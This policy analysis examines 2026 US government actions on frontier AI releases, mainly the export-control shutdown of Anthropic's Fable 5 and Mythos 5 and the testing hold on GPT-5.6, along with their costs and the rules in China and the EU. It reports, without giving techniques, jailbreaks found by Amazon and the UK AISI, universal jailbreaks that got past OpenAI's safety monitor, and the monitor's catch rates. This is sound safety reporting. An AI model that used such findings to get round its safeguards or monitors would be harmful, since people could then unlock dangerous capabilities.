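None of these steps requires a company to hold a model back. An auditor can examine a developer's controls at any time of year, so the added delay is probably close to zero. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) noted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that some of the companies were already doing part of what they promised. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told them he was skeptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing".

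The main American rivals all signed the accord, which sets it apart from a promise by a single company. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, a rule that binds everyone makes everyone better off. But a company that can quietly cut its controls and lose only its moral standing isn't really bound, and it has almost the same reason to hurry as before.

Trump had promised earlier that day to "never stifle the growth" of AI. Yet the accord he signed included a line that it might eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". Zuckerberg, who had lobbied against the May order, told reporters the accord was "a start".

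## The 18-day shutdown of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the order on voluntary reviews, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which were already on sale. Export controls, a much older power than the order, limit what companies may sell or show to foreigners. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, called this the first time a government had caused the suspension of general access to a model.

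| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic launches Fable 5 for everyone and Mythos 5 for selected partners |
| 12 June | The department's letter arrives at 5:21pm in Washington, and Anthropic disables both models |
| 26 June | The government lets Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for more than 100 US companies and agencies |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide on Anthropic's own platforms |

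The order lasted 18 days, and most customers got Fable back on the nineteenth day. Those who used it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud waited a little longer.

Both models were tested before release. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it had worked with the US government, the UK AISI and private testers, who together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch. None found a jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic expected people to find narrower ones.

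Researchers at Amazon soon found one, and Fable then pointed out some software flaws. Amazon has invested about $8 billion in Anthropic and also competes with it. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, relayed reports that Amazon took the finding to the White House, possibly after telling Anthropic.

People still disagree about how serious the weakness was. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including one of OpenAI's, could identify the same flaws. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the ability a normal feature of any model that writes secure code. David Sacks said that Anthropic had "refused to fix" the problem and that it was "easily resolved". If he is right, Anthropic had a warning and could have avoided the shutdown. Anthropic says the government's letter gave no specific details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence.

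### Why an order about foreigners closed the models to everyone

The Commerce Secretary's letter required Anthropic to get a special export license before giving foreigners access, according to Bloomberg's account in Oninvest. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Under US export law, showing controlled technology to a foreigner there can count as exporting it (a "deemed export").

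Suppose a Chicago bank has 200 programmers, ten of them foreign. Their coding tool sends every request to Anthropic through the bank's account, so Anthropic can't tell who typed it. To obey the order and keep the other 190 connected, the bank would have to identify the ten foreign programmers and block them from every tool that uses Fable. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality itself, and the order took effect immediately.

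Anthropic kept selling its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, so most customers lost access to the best model but could still use the company's service.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier, a small AI system that screens for risky requests and sends them to Opus 4.8 instead. In more than 99% of cases, it blocks the technique Amazon found. Anthropic also wrote that CAISI, the Commerce Department's own testing body, had tested both the new safeguards and the old ones that had prompted the department's order, and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

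The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Within days of Fable's return, some users complained that it was worse than before. The total setback was therefore a little larger than the lost days.

Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, with staff and computing power to help test them. It also proposed a common scale for rating jailbreaks by how much they add to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easy they are to use and how easy they are to find. If weaker models can do the same thing, Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure. The two sides would have had less to argue about in June if they had already agreed on such a scale.

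### What the shutdown cost in sales

Fable 5 cost twice as much to use as Opus 4.8, but The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5* reported that subscribers would get it at no extra charge until 22 June. Anthropic therefore lost no extra fees from subscribers for more than half of the shutdown. After the models returned, Anthropic offered another free period and extended it to 12 July, which delayed the extra charges by 20 days, from 23 June to 13 July.

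Outsiders can only estimate the total loss. Anthropic's run-rate revenue rose from $47 billion in May to more than $65 billion at the end of July, according to a Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail (2026). If the run rate was about $55 billion in mid-June, Anthropic was taking in roughly $150 million a day, or $2.9 billion over 19 days. Customers might have spent a fifth of that, or about $570 million, on Fable, though that share is a guess. If they all did the same work with Opus 4.8 at half the price, Anthropic lost about $290 million, or 2.5% of its revenue for the quarter. If they stopped the work altogether, it lost about $570 million.

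Anthropic still beat its second-quarter projections. Before the order, it had reportedly projected revenue of $10.9 billion and an operating profit of $559 million, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. Actual revenue was $11.6 billion, and operating profit was about $1.0 billion. Revenue might have been even higher without the shutdown.

The investment newsletter Weiss Ratings, in *Anthropic's $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*, rightly objects to treating the run rate as evidence that the shutdown did no harm, because the May figure dates from before Fable's launch. Anthropic's run rate grew by about $8 billion a month from the end of 2025 to mid-May, and by about $7 billion a month from then to the end of July. The shutdown could explain that small slowdown, but so could many other things. Still, the figures make it unlikely that a large share of customers had left by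 the end of July.

There is also little sign that OpenAI benefited from the shutdown. Its run rate was just over $40 billion in August, well behind Anthropic's, according to Fortune (2026), although the two companies may calculate the figure differently. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government had asked OpenAI to limit its newest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. Anthropic might have lost more customers if OpenAI, its main rival, had been free to sell them a better model that month.

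The Pentagon, the most visible customer to leave, had been moving its AI work off Anthropic's models since the dispute over military use, months before the order. On 15 June it announced that it had moved at least two thirds of that work.

Mowshowitz doesn't list the shutdown among his reasons for Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter. One of his reasons, Fable's data-retention terms, is related to safety. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks, and it admitted in June that this "carries real costs for us with customers". It made that choice before the government stepped in.

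### Forecasts before and after the order

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had estimated what Anthropic would be worth 90 days after listing its shares. It repeated the estimate on 18 June, while the models were still off, and reran parts of it on 1 July.

FutureSearch's median is the valuation with half of possible futures above it and half below. The worst 10% of futures, called the lower tail, fall below the low end of its range. Bad news can make the lower tail much worse without changing the median.

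| Forecast | Before the order | 18 June | 1 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median valuation | $1.05 trillion | $1.09 trillion | about $1.1 trillion |
| Low end of valuation | $750bn | $627bn | about $720bn |
| Median listing date | 20 December 2026 | 15 December 2026 | November 2026 |
| Late end of listing date | May 2027 | April 2028 | 2027 |
| Chance of a listing by 21 May 2027 | about 88% | about 78% | – |

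FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) attributes the later dates to disclosure rather than lost customers. Anthropic would have to describe the order in its prospectus, regulators might ask about it, and one extra round of questions could push the listing into 2027. FutureSearch kept its median forecast of $93 billion for Anthropic's run rate in May 2027. Claude Code, the company's fast-growing programming tool, could still run on the older models.

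After the government lifted the order, the low end of the valuation recovered about three quarters of what it had lost. FutureSearch did not expect a full recovery, because investors now knew that the government could switch off Anthropic's best product.

The steady median may hide some damage. SpaceX's shares rose 19% on their first day of trading, also 12 June, according to Stocktwits. FutureSearch thinks the listing caused the rise in its median for Anthropic. If the listing added $80 billion, for instance, the order could have taken away $40 billion and the median would still have risen by the same $40 billion. The medians are also one company's judgments, and nobody traded at those prices.

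Anthropic listed about four weeks before the December median and at a much higher valuation, $1.5 trillion. Strong demand led the company to increase the offer from 825 million shares to 980 million (Krudy, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*, 2026). The first trades were 34% above the offer price (Euronews, *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut*, 2026). Some investors stayed away. Will Hobbs of the investment firm Brooks Macdonald told Krudy that the valuation was "too rich for our tastes", but the doubts he named were about competition and the size of the market. FutureSearch's valuation forecast is for 90 days after the listing, so nobody can score it until February 2027.

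### How markets reacted in June

The letter reached Anthropic on a Friday, more than an hour after the US stock market closed. Traders could still react through a contract that tracks the value of Anthropic's shares, which had been near a record high after Fable's launch. The contract fell 3.7%, according to the news aggregator Feedbagel's *Anthropic pre-IPO shares drop 3.7% after US government orders shutdown*.

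Investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, and 3.7% of that is about $36 billion, roughly twelve times the revenue that all of Anthropic's models would have brought in during the shutdown. This would suggest that traders were much more worried about what the government might do next than about three weeks of sales. But the outstanding bets on the contract were worth only about $8.6 million, and a few nervous sellers can move the price in a market that small.

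There is no good evidence that the order moved the shares of Amazon, Google or Nvidia. Amazon's shares should have been the most sensitive because, according to Roytburg, its stake in Anthropic had produced more than half of its record profit in the previous quarter. But Amazon also sells rival models, and when the market reopened on Monday, investors had a weekend of other news to react to.

### How a shutdown differs from a scheduled test

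When testers examine a model before its launch, no customer depends on it yet. Fable's customers had only three days to build it into their products, but some could have been using it without choosing to. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, pointed to companies whose systems automatically switch to the newest model. The firm also warned that replacing Fable with another model might require rechecking contracts and data rules.

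A scheduled test also has an end date, but on 12 June nobody at Anthropic could tell customers whether to wait or to rebuild their products around something else. David Linthicum, a cloud-computing analyst, expected the standoff to end within 48 hours. On 18 June, FutureSearch's median forecast for Fable's return was 22 July, with a 10% chance that it would still be off after January 2027.

The order was therefore harsher than a 30-day review in almost every way except length, yet it did little visible damage to Anthropic's revenue or valuation. A scheduled review of one model would probably do less damage. Opponents of required testing can fairly reply that the shutdown happened once, while a review would apply to every important model, and repeated delays are expensive for a company growing as fast as Anthropic was in early 2026.

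They can also point out that Anthropic had its model tested and the government shut it down anyway. This is a good argument against testing without an agreed pass mark. Testers had expected narrow jailbreaks, but nobody had decided how serious a jailbreak had to be before the government would act. A rule could have set that threshold before the launch.

### Whether unpredictability cost more than the lost days

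Suppose investors value a company at $1 trillion and then learn that the government can close its best models without notice. They think there is a 2% chance that it will one day do so for good, which would cut the company's value by 30%. On average this possibility costs them 0.02 × 0.30 × $1 trillion, or $6 billion. That is about 20 times the $290 million in the estimate of lost sales, even though the closure will probably never happen. (The percentages are invented.)

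FutureSearch's forecasts and the fall in the contract both fit this explanation, since most of the damage came from the chance of something much worse. The listing is evidence against it, because buyers paid more than the expected range even though they knew about the June order from the prospectus. Anthropic warned in the prospectus that similar actions could happen again and do "significant reputational harm", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). It also warned that its views on AI safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. The unpredictability probably hurt Anthropic more than the lost days did, but neither did much harm to a company growing that fast. A smaller developer with one good model and six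 months of cash might not have survived the same order.

### The "chilling effect"

Linthicum told Roytburg that sudden interventions have a "chilling effect" on research. He thought OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model for fear of losing billions in revenue to a similar order, and that foreign customers might turn to suppliers in their own countries. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, thought investors would start to doubt whether American AI companies were a safe investment (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Anthropic wrote that applying the government's standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments", because every model has narrow jailbreaks.

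Companies still released new models, however. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 widely in July and began releasing Astra in September, and Anthropic released several more models before its listing. Linthicum had also predicted another clash with Anthropic within six weeks, but no second order followed. The government can't have been applying the standard Anthropic feared, because it let Fable return while Anthropic still said no model could be fully safe from jailbreaks.

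Other people blamed Anthropic itself. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, wrote that a company that keeps presenting its product as a weapon in press releases should expect a government to believe it eventually. But the government's request to OpenAI that same month suggests that Anthropic's press releases were not the whole reason, so quieter marketing might not have protected its rivals.

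Some hesitation before a release may be good if developers use the time to fix weaknesses. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". *Fable’s Return and Fallout* is more doubtful about government intervention but argues that a predictable process would at least encourage investment. Chris Wysopal, a co-founder of the security firm Veracode, thinks officials should normally tell the developer about a jailbreak and let it fix the problem. He pointed out that companies use the same models to find flaws in their own software, so a shutdown hurts defenders as well as attackers.

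The order could have harmed research more than sales. It barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the company's best models, and Marcus expected it to lead many Chinese-born researchers at American AI companies to go home. A pre-release review doesn't have to restrict a developer's own staff, although the framework officials showed companies in August limits employees' access to a model while the government has it.

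## The 13-day hold on GPT-5.6

OpenAI had GPT-5.6 ready while Anthropic's two models were offline. At the Trump administration's request, OpenAI released it to only about 20 approved companies on 26 June 2026. Federal testers worked on the model for the 13 days before everyone else got it on 9 July, so this is the closest the US has come to a government test delaying a release.

### From the request to the release

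Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff about the limited preview on Wednesday 24 June, The Information reported. In a memo the next day, he wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". The request to limit the release came from two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

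OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month by then. It thought it might have to stagger the release, but it didn't expect officials to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that in practice OpenAI sent the government names and the government gave feedback.

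CAISI ran more tests during the preview, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a green light. OpenAI announced the launch date that night and began expanding the preview worldwide, according to 9to5Mac.

The White House denied having approved anything. "No such permission is required or granted," an official said in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*. That is formally correct under the June executive order. But the government had just used export controls against Anthropic, so OpenAI had good reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion. Representative Lori Trahan objected that officials were deciding "company by company" who could use the newest model, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*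 (2026).

### What the testers found

GPT-5.6 comes in three versions: Sol, the strongest, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on the day of the general release, gives the fullest account of the tests. OpenAI rated all three versions "High" for hacking, one level below "Critical". In OpenAI's hardest test, Sol spent days looking for flaws in widely used software, including web browsers. It found flaws and some building blocks of an attack, but never produced a complete attack that worked.

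Outside testers disagreed about how much more dangerous Sol was than GPT-5.5, which was already on general sale. The UK AISI had both models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Sol finished it in 7 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2. The security firm Irregular, using different tests, rated Sol's hacking ability as equal to GPT-5.5's or slightly better. Irregular's result gives little reason to hold back Sol after allowing GPT-5.5's release, but the UK AISI's gives more.

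The UK AISI also attacked the safeguards. In every round it found universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of forbidden request, often within hours. The testers had help that a real attacker wouldn't have, such as the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and access to the monitor's reasoning. OpenAI worked to fix each reported jailbreak, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

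OpenAI launched anyway, nine days after the government lifted its order against Anthropic. Officials had imposed that order because of a narrow jailbreak in a model whose testers had found no universal jailbreak. They may have had undisclosed reasons, but from the outside the two decisions are hard to reconcile.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 included a section on CAISI's hacking tests. The hacking and safeguards sections of the GPT-5.6 card contain no CAISI results, in line with the White House's June instruction to keep them private. The public therefore knows that the government tested GPT-5.6 during the hold, but not whether it found anything.

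### What OpenAI changed

Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with officials, but he didn't describe them (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). Comparing the July system card with OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), published 13 days earlier, gives some clues to what changed.

In July, OpenAI added that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, an approach it called more conservative. The safeguards also block some harmless requests, so users of ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, can easily retry a blocked request on a weaker model. OpenAI also said that individuals in its program for vetted security workers must turn on stronger account protection to keep using its best hacking models, and that it is taking steps to restrict access in high-risk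 countries.

The monitor performed about as well as before on OpenAI's test set. It caught 80.6% of dangerous hacking conversations, down from 81.6%, and still caught 94.8% of dangerous biology conversations. The tighter blocking may therefore come from a stricter policy rather than a better monitor.

None of this proves that the government asked for the changes. Private testers and the UK AISI were also reporting weaknesses in those weeks, so OpenAI might have made the same fixes without CAISI.

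### OpenAI's objection and Altman's praise

On the day the hold began, OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that "this kind of government access process" should not become the long-term default. It said the process keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including ordinary users, businesses, foreign partners and cyber defenders.

The argument about defenders is the most serious. OpenAI's tests suggested that Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, and the company expects this advantage to shrink as models improve. If OpenAI is right, every week of delay uses up some of the time in which defenders have the advantage. But the argument depends on safeguards keeping attackers from using the same model, and the UK AISI kept getting past those safeguards. The government could also have let more defenders into the preview without shortening the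 tests, and the short list of customers probably hurt defenders more than the tests did.

By 9 July, Altman sounded much happier. He told CNBC that the process had been "very productive" and that the government's technical capability had impressed him. He thought such testing was good if it was "understandable, fair and quick", and he expected the next round to go more smoothly.

Altman could sincerely hold both views. OpenAI had objected to officials choosing its customers, while Altman was praising the quality of their testing. He also had reasons to be polite. OpenAI would soon need the same officials' goodwill for its next model, and Quartz reported that Altman had confirmed ongoing talks about the government taking a stake in OpenAI.

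OpenAI's later behavior is somewhat better evidence than the praise. In September, Altman confirmed that the administration had reviewed GPT-6 Astra. He said the process was voluntary and added, "But we of course did it," according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). After what happened in June, though, few companies would have wanted to refuse.

### How much of the 13 days was extra

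OpenAI never announced an original launch date. *GPT-5.6 Release Preview* (DrMBL) reports that shortly before the preview, traders on the betting site Polymarket put the chance of a launch between 22 and 28 June at about 52%. That is weak evidence that OpenAI planned a June launch, but *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) also describes OpenAI as having postponed one. If OpenAI would otherwise have released the model to everyone on 26 June, the hold delayed the general release by the full 13 days.

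OpenAI might have needed some of that time anyway. Four private groups began attacking the safeguards on 3 June and continued for more than a month. Roytburg and Nolan reported on 26 June that people would carry out these tests for two more weeks before launch, which would have been until 10 July, a day after the actual release. OpenAI also wanted to use the preview to learn how often its safeguards interfered with legitimate work. In the June card, it judged the safeguards sufficient only "for the preview period", and it extended that judgment to general availability in July.

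| What OpenAI would have done without the request | General availability | Added delay |
|---|---|---|
| Launched to everyone on the day of the preview | 26 June | 13 days |
| Waited for one month of private testing | 3 July | 6 days |
| Waited for the two further weeks of human tests | 10 July | None |

The last row is the least likely. OpenAI launched while the UK AISI still expected to find more jailbreaks, and it continues testing its models after release, so unfinished tests don't normally stop a launch. It may have scheduled the two extra weeks only because the hold had made the time available. Altman also told staff that the company did not prefer the limited release. An added delay of 6 to 13 days seems the best estimate. The delay could be longer if the talks in early June had already pushed the launch back, but there is no sign that they did.

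A shortage of computers probably doesn't explain the wait. OpenAI planned to offer an especially fast version of Sol on Cerebras chips in July, at first only to selected customers because capacity was limited. That restriction didn't apply to the ordinary version.

Some outsiders had been using GPT-5.6 long before the hold. Pietro Schirano, who runs the software company MagicPath AI, wrote that he had been testing it "for months", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*. Theo Browne of the chatbot company T3 Chat wrote that he had struggled to work without it "when we lost access". If Browne lost access because of the hold, the government's request took the model away from people who already relied on it. Testing the model before any outside use would avoid this.

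The government's involvement lasted about six weeks, from late May to 9 July. Most of that time overlapped with OpenAI's own work, so the added delay was less than a third of the review's length, even by the highest estimate in the table.

### What the wait cost OpenAI

The hold delayed the cheaper versions, Terra and Luna, along with Sol. OpenAI charges $5 per million tokens (pieces of text) sent to Sol, $2.50 for Terra and $1 for Luna. Altman promoted the release mainly as better value for money, so the hold affected both customers who wanted lower bills and those who wanted the strongest model. It could have helped OpenAI's revenue for a few days, because Terra performs about as well as GPT-5.5 at half the price, and customers who would have switched to it had to keep paying the old price.

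OpenAI's run-rate revenue was just over $40 billion in August, or about $110 million a day. If GPT-5.6 raised sales by a hypothetical 10% from its first day, a delay of 6 to 13 days would have cost OpenAI $65 million to $145 million. The higher amount is about 1.4% of a quarter's revenue at August's rate.

OpenAI was also lucky in its timing. Anthropic's best model, Fable 5, was offline until 1 July, so Anthropic had only eight days when Fable 5 was on general sale and GPT-5.6 was not. Early reviews of GPT-5.6 were enthusiastic. Several people who had tried both preferred Fable for the hardest problems and GPT-5.6 for everyday work.

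OpenAI's run rate had grown to about $50 billion by the end of September, far below what investors had guessed. Two weeks of lost sales can't explain so large a gap unless many customers left for good, which is unlikely given the growth since August.

The effect on fundraising is harder to judge. At the same meeting where he announced the limited preview, Altman told staff that he was leaning toward moving OpenAI's stock market listing from 2026 to 2027. SiliconANGLE's *As OpenAI staggers GPT-5.6 rollout for government vetting, it may delay IPO* (2026) reports that shares in SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, then fell. The two pieces of news came out together, so we can't tell from the fall what investors thought of the hold. The later listing is the more obvious reason for the fall, because SoftBank would have to wait longer for a public market in its OpenAI stake.

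### The releases that followed

OpenAI did not slow down afterward. It updated GPT-5.6 in August and began the limited preview of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 56 days after GPT-5.6 became generally available. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna followed on 22 September. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists safety reports for several later releases, including GPT-6.1 Terra and two October updates. GPT-6.2 Astra was out by early December.

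DrMBL counted GPT-5.6 as the sixth major release in the GPT-5 series in ten months, or roughly one every two months. Astra came out on about the same schedule, even though OpenAI had paused some of its training in August.

This is good evidence that OpenAI could continue its research while officials tested a finished model. It is weaker evidence that the hold had no effect on Astra, because OpenAI had probably been working on Astra since well before June and might have released it a week earlier if its experts had not been answering questions in Washington.

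### Why the revenue figures can't show that the hold was free

Nobody can observe what OpenAI would have earned if it had launched GPT-5.6 in June. Its published run rates are rounded to the nearest few billion dollars, so they would look the same whether the hold cost nothing or $145 million. Fable's return also affected sales in those weeks, as a summer lull may have, and either could have had a bigger effect than the hold.

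Some harm from the hold would never appear in OpenAI's accounts. A hospital that would have used Sol to find a flaw in its software on 28 June might not have found it until 12 July, or until after an attacker did. A foreign company might have seen the US government choosing OpenAI's customers and signed a contract with a supplier outside the United States.

OpenAI could also wait more easily than most developers because it had GPT-5.5 to sell in the meantime and its main rival, Anthropic, was in trouble with the government. It might have lost more customers in a hold of the same length in September, when Anthropic was free to release new models.

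Only OpenAI knows when it had planned to launch GPT-5.6. Developers could easily provide better evidence by recording their planned launch date before each review began and publishing it afterward, along with the date CAISI received the model. Anyone could then work out how much delay the review added.

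## Rules already in force in China, the European Union and US states

In June 2026, the US government held back models through one-off decisions that developers could not have read about in advance. By then, China, the European Union and California had written rules for AI developers. New York and Illinois will start enforcing theirs in January 2027. Only China's rules require a company to get official acceptance before a launch.

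### China's test and registration

China's Interim Measures on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. They require a security assessment and a filing for any service with "public opinion attributes" or the capacity for "social mobilization", which covers almost any public chatbot. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, describe two filings. One covers the algorithm and goes to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, and the other covers the generative AI service and goes to the regulator's provincial office. The algorithm filing shouldn't delay a launch, because a company may make it up to ten working days after the service starts. The generative AI filing has to come before launch, and the Interim Measures set no deadline for officials to process it.

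A Chinese technical standard from February 2024 lists 31 risks that a company has to test for, including content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of people's rights and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. The company writes its own test questions. It needs at least 2,000 general questions, plus at least 500 that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The last group covers subjects such as Chinese history and political institutions, so a developer can't pass by making the model refuse everything sensitive.

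| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Answers to general test questions | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

Published pass marks let a developer work out its chances of passing before it applies. A model that gives acceptable answers 92% of the time will pass the 1,000-question test about 99 times in 100, while one at 89% will pass about one time in six. Anthropic had no such published pass mark for Fable 5.

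The Chinese process was less predictable in practice than it appears in the table, because officials also test the model themselves. In July 2024 an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times that its model had failed the first time for unclear reasons. The company guessed at the problem, adjusted the model and passed the second time, but the process took months. The Wall Street Journal reported that month that companies were preparing 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, at least ten times the official minimum.

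The first big launches also came months after the companies had shown their products. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023 and opened it to the public on 31 August, 168 days later. Alibaba took 155 days with its chatbot, Tongyi Qianwen. These gaps are upper limits on the delay the rules added, because the final rules didn't exist until July and both companies were still improving their models and letting in invited users.

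The regulator has accepted many more services since then. Cui (2025) gives its early totals in China Daily, and Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) reports the count of 346 for March 2025. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the total for the end of 2025, and Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules around the world, has the latest total.

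| Date | Services filed in total | New filings per month since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | – |
| August 2024 | 188 | 16 |
| December 2024 | 302 | 29 |
| March 2025 | 346 | 15 |
| July 2025 | more than 490 | about 36 |
| December 2025 | 748 | about 52 |
| February 2026 | 796 | 24 |

The regulator clearly became able to process more filings, but the total doesn't show how long each company waited. It could accept 50 services a month even if each had waited six months. It also doesn't publish how many applications it rejected or how many companies gave up.

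### Chinese releases the rule doesn't reach

The rule applies to services for the public in mainland China. A developer doesn't have to file to use a new model internally, do research with it or sell it only abroad. Posting a model's weights online also seems to fall outside the rule, since that isn't in itself a service to the Chinese public. The leading Chinese developers release many of their best models this way.

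A company that builds an app on someone else's filed model only has to register the app with the local office. MLex counted 330 such registrations in 2025. It is less clear when a new version of a filed service needs a new filing. Big changes probably require one, but developers have updated their models so often that a full review each time seems unlikely.

DeepSeek's service was on the list by March 2025. The company made six releases that year, about as many as a leading American developer: R1 in January, an update to V3 in March, a new R1 in May, V3.1 in August, an experimental V3.2 in September and the finished V3.2 in December. Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Max in January, the Qwen3 family in April, several updates in July and Qwen3-Max in September.

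Investment grew as well. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan, then about $52 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, more than it had spent on them in the previous ten years. So a country can require registration before public launch and still have frequent releases and an investment boom. But waiting put Chinese developers at less of a disadvantage, because their domestic rivals faced the same rule and OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China.

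Apple launched its AI features, Apple Intelligence, in the United States in October 2024 and chose Alibaba as its partner for China. In June 2025 the Financial Times reported that the two companies' applications had stalled at the Chinese regulator because of trade tensions. If that account is right, the delay had little to do with the test. An approval system with no deadline lets officials hold up a product for reasons unrelated to testing, and new applicants still face that risk even though 796 filings have succeeded.

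The Chinese case also complicates the argument that American reviews would help China. Chinese developers already face a compulsory test that can block a launch. But the test mostly covers political and social content, and a developer can run it with lists of questions. It doesn't measure whether a model can hack into a bank's systems. Hacking tests like those OpenAI ran on Astra take much more expert work, so China's waits are a poor guide to how long a review of dangerous capabilities would take.

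### What the European Union requires by launch day

The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. Its developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

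Most of the detail is in a voluntary code of practice, which gives developers a recognized way to show that they comply with the Act. According to the European Commission, the code's safety chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show in another way that it complies.

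The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the safety process. The developer first writes a framework that defines which risks it will accept, and must confirm the framework at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. It runs lighter tests throughout development and a full risk assessment before launch. If it finds a risk unacceptable by its own criteria, it must add safeguards and assess the model again. It may reuse earlier results that still apply.

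The law firm BCLP explains that the developer must also send a report on the model to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, before launch. A company acting in good faith can send an interim report and take up to 15 more business days to finish the full one. The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report before the launch.

The code treats at least 20 business days as adequate for most evaluations, much more time than some of OpenAI's testers had in 2025. A developer that finishes a model on Sunday 1 March 2026 and plans to launch on 1 April could start testing on Monday and finish on 27 March, without delaying the launch. A developer that planned to launch after one week of tests, as OpenAI did with the catastrophic-risk tests for GPT-4o, would have to launch about three weeks later.

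CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, said the chapter goes "far beyond current industry practices" and noted that a developer must also repeat the process before a significant update. If CSET is right, European rules create extra work. Whether that work also delays a launch depends on how much of it the company can do while still improving the model.

For the first year, the EU could do little to punish a frontier developer that skipped these steps. The AI Office's enforcement powers began in August 2026 for new models and will extend to older ones in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. The Commission can now demand documents, test a model itself, order changes or have the model withdrawn from the European market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three percent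 of annual revenue is about 11 days of sales, so a developer that received the maximum fine would lose money if it had gained less than that by skipping its assessment.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing another part of the Act, the rules for "high-risk" systems such as software that screens job applicants. The start date would move from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into products. Headlines about a delayed AI Act usually refer to these rules. The proposal left frontier developers' testing and reporting duties in place.

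### Why AI products reached Europe late

Europeans waited longer than Americans for several well-known AI products, and people often blame the AI Act. The table lists the reasons companies or regulators gave at the time.

| Product | First launch | EU launch | Gap | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Bard | March 2023 | July 2023 | 4 months | Privacy law |
| Meta AI | September 2023 | March 2025 | 18 months | Privacy law |
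| Llama 3.2 models that read images | September 2024 | Withheld at launch | – | Mainly privacy law |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months | Competition law |
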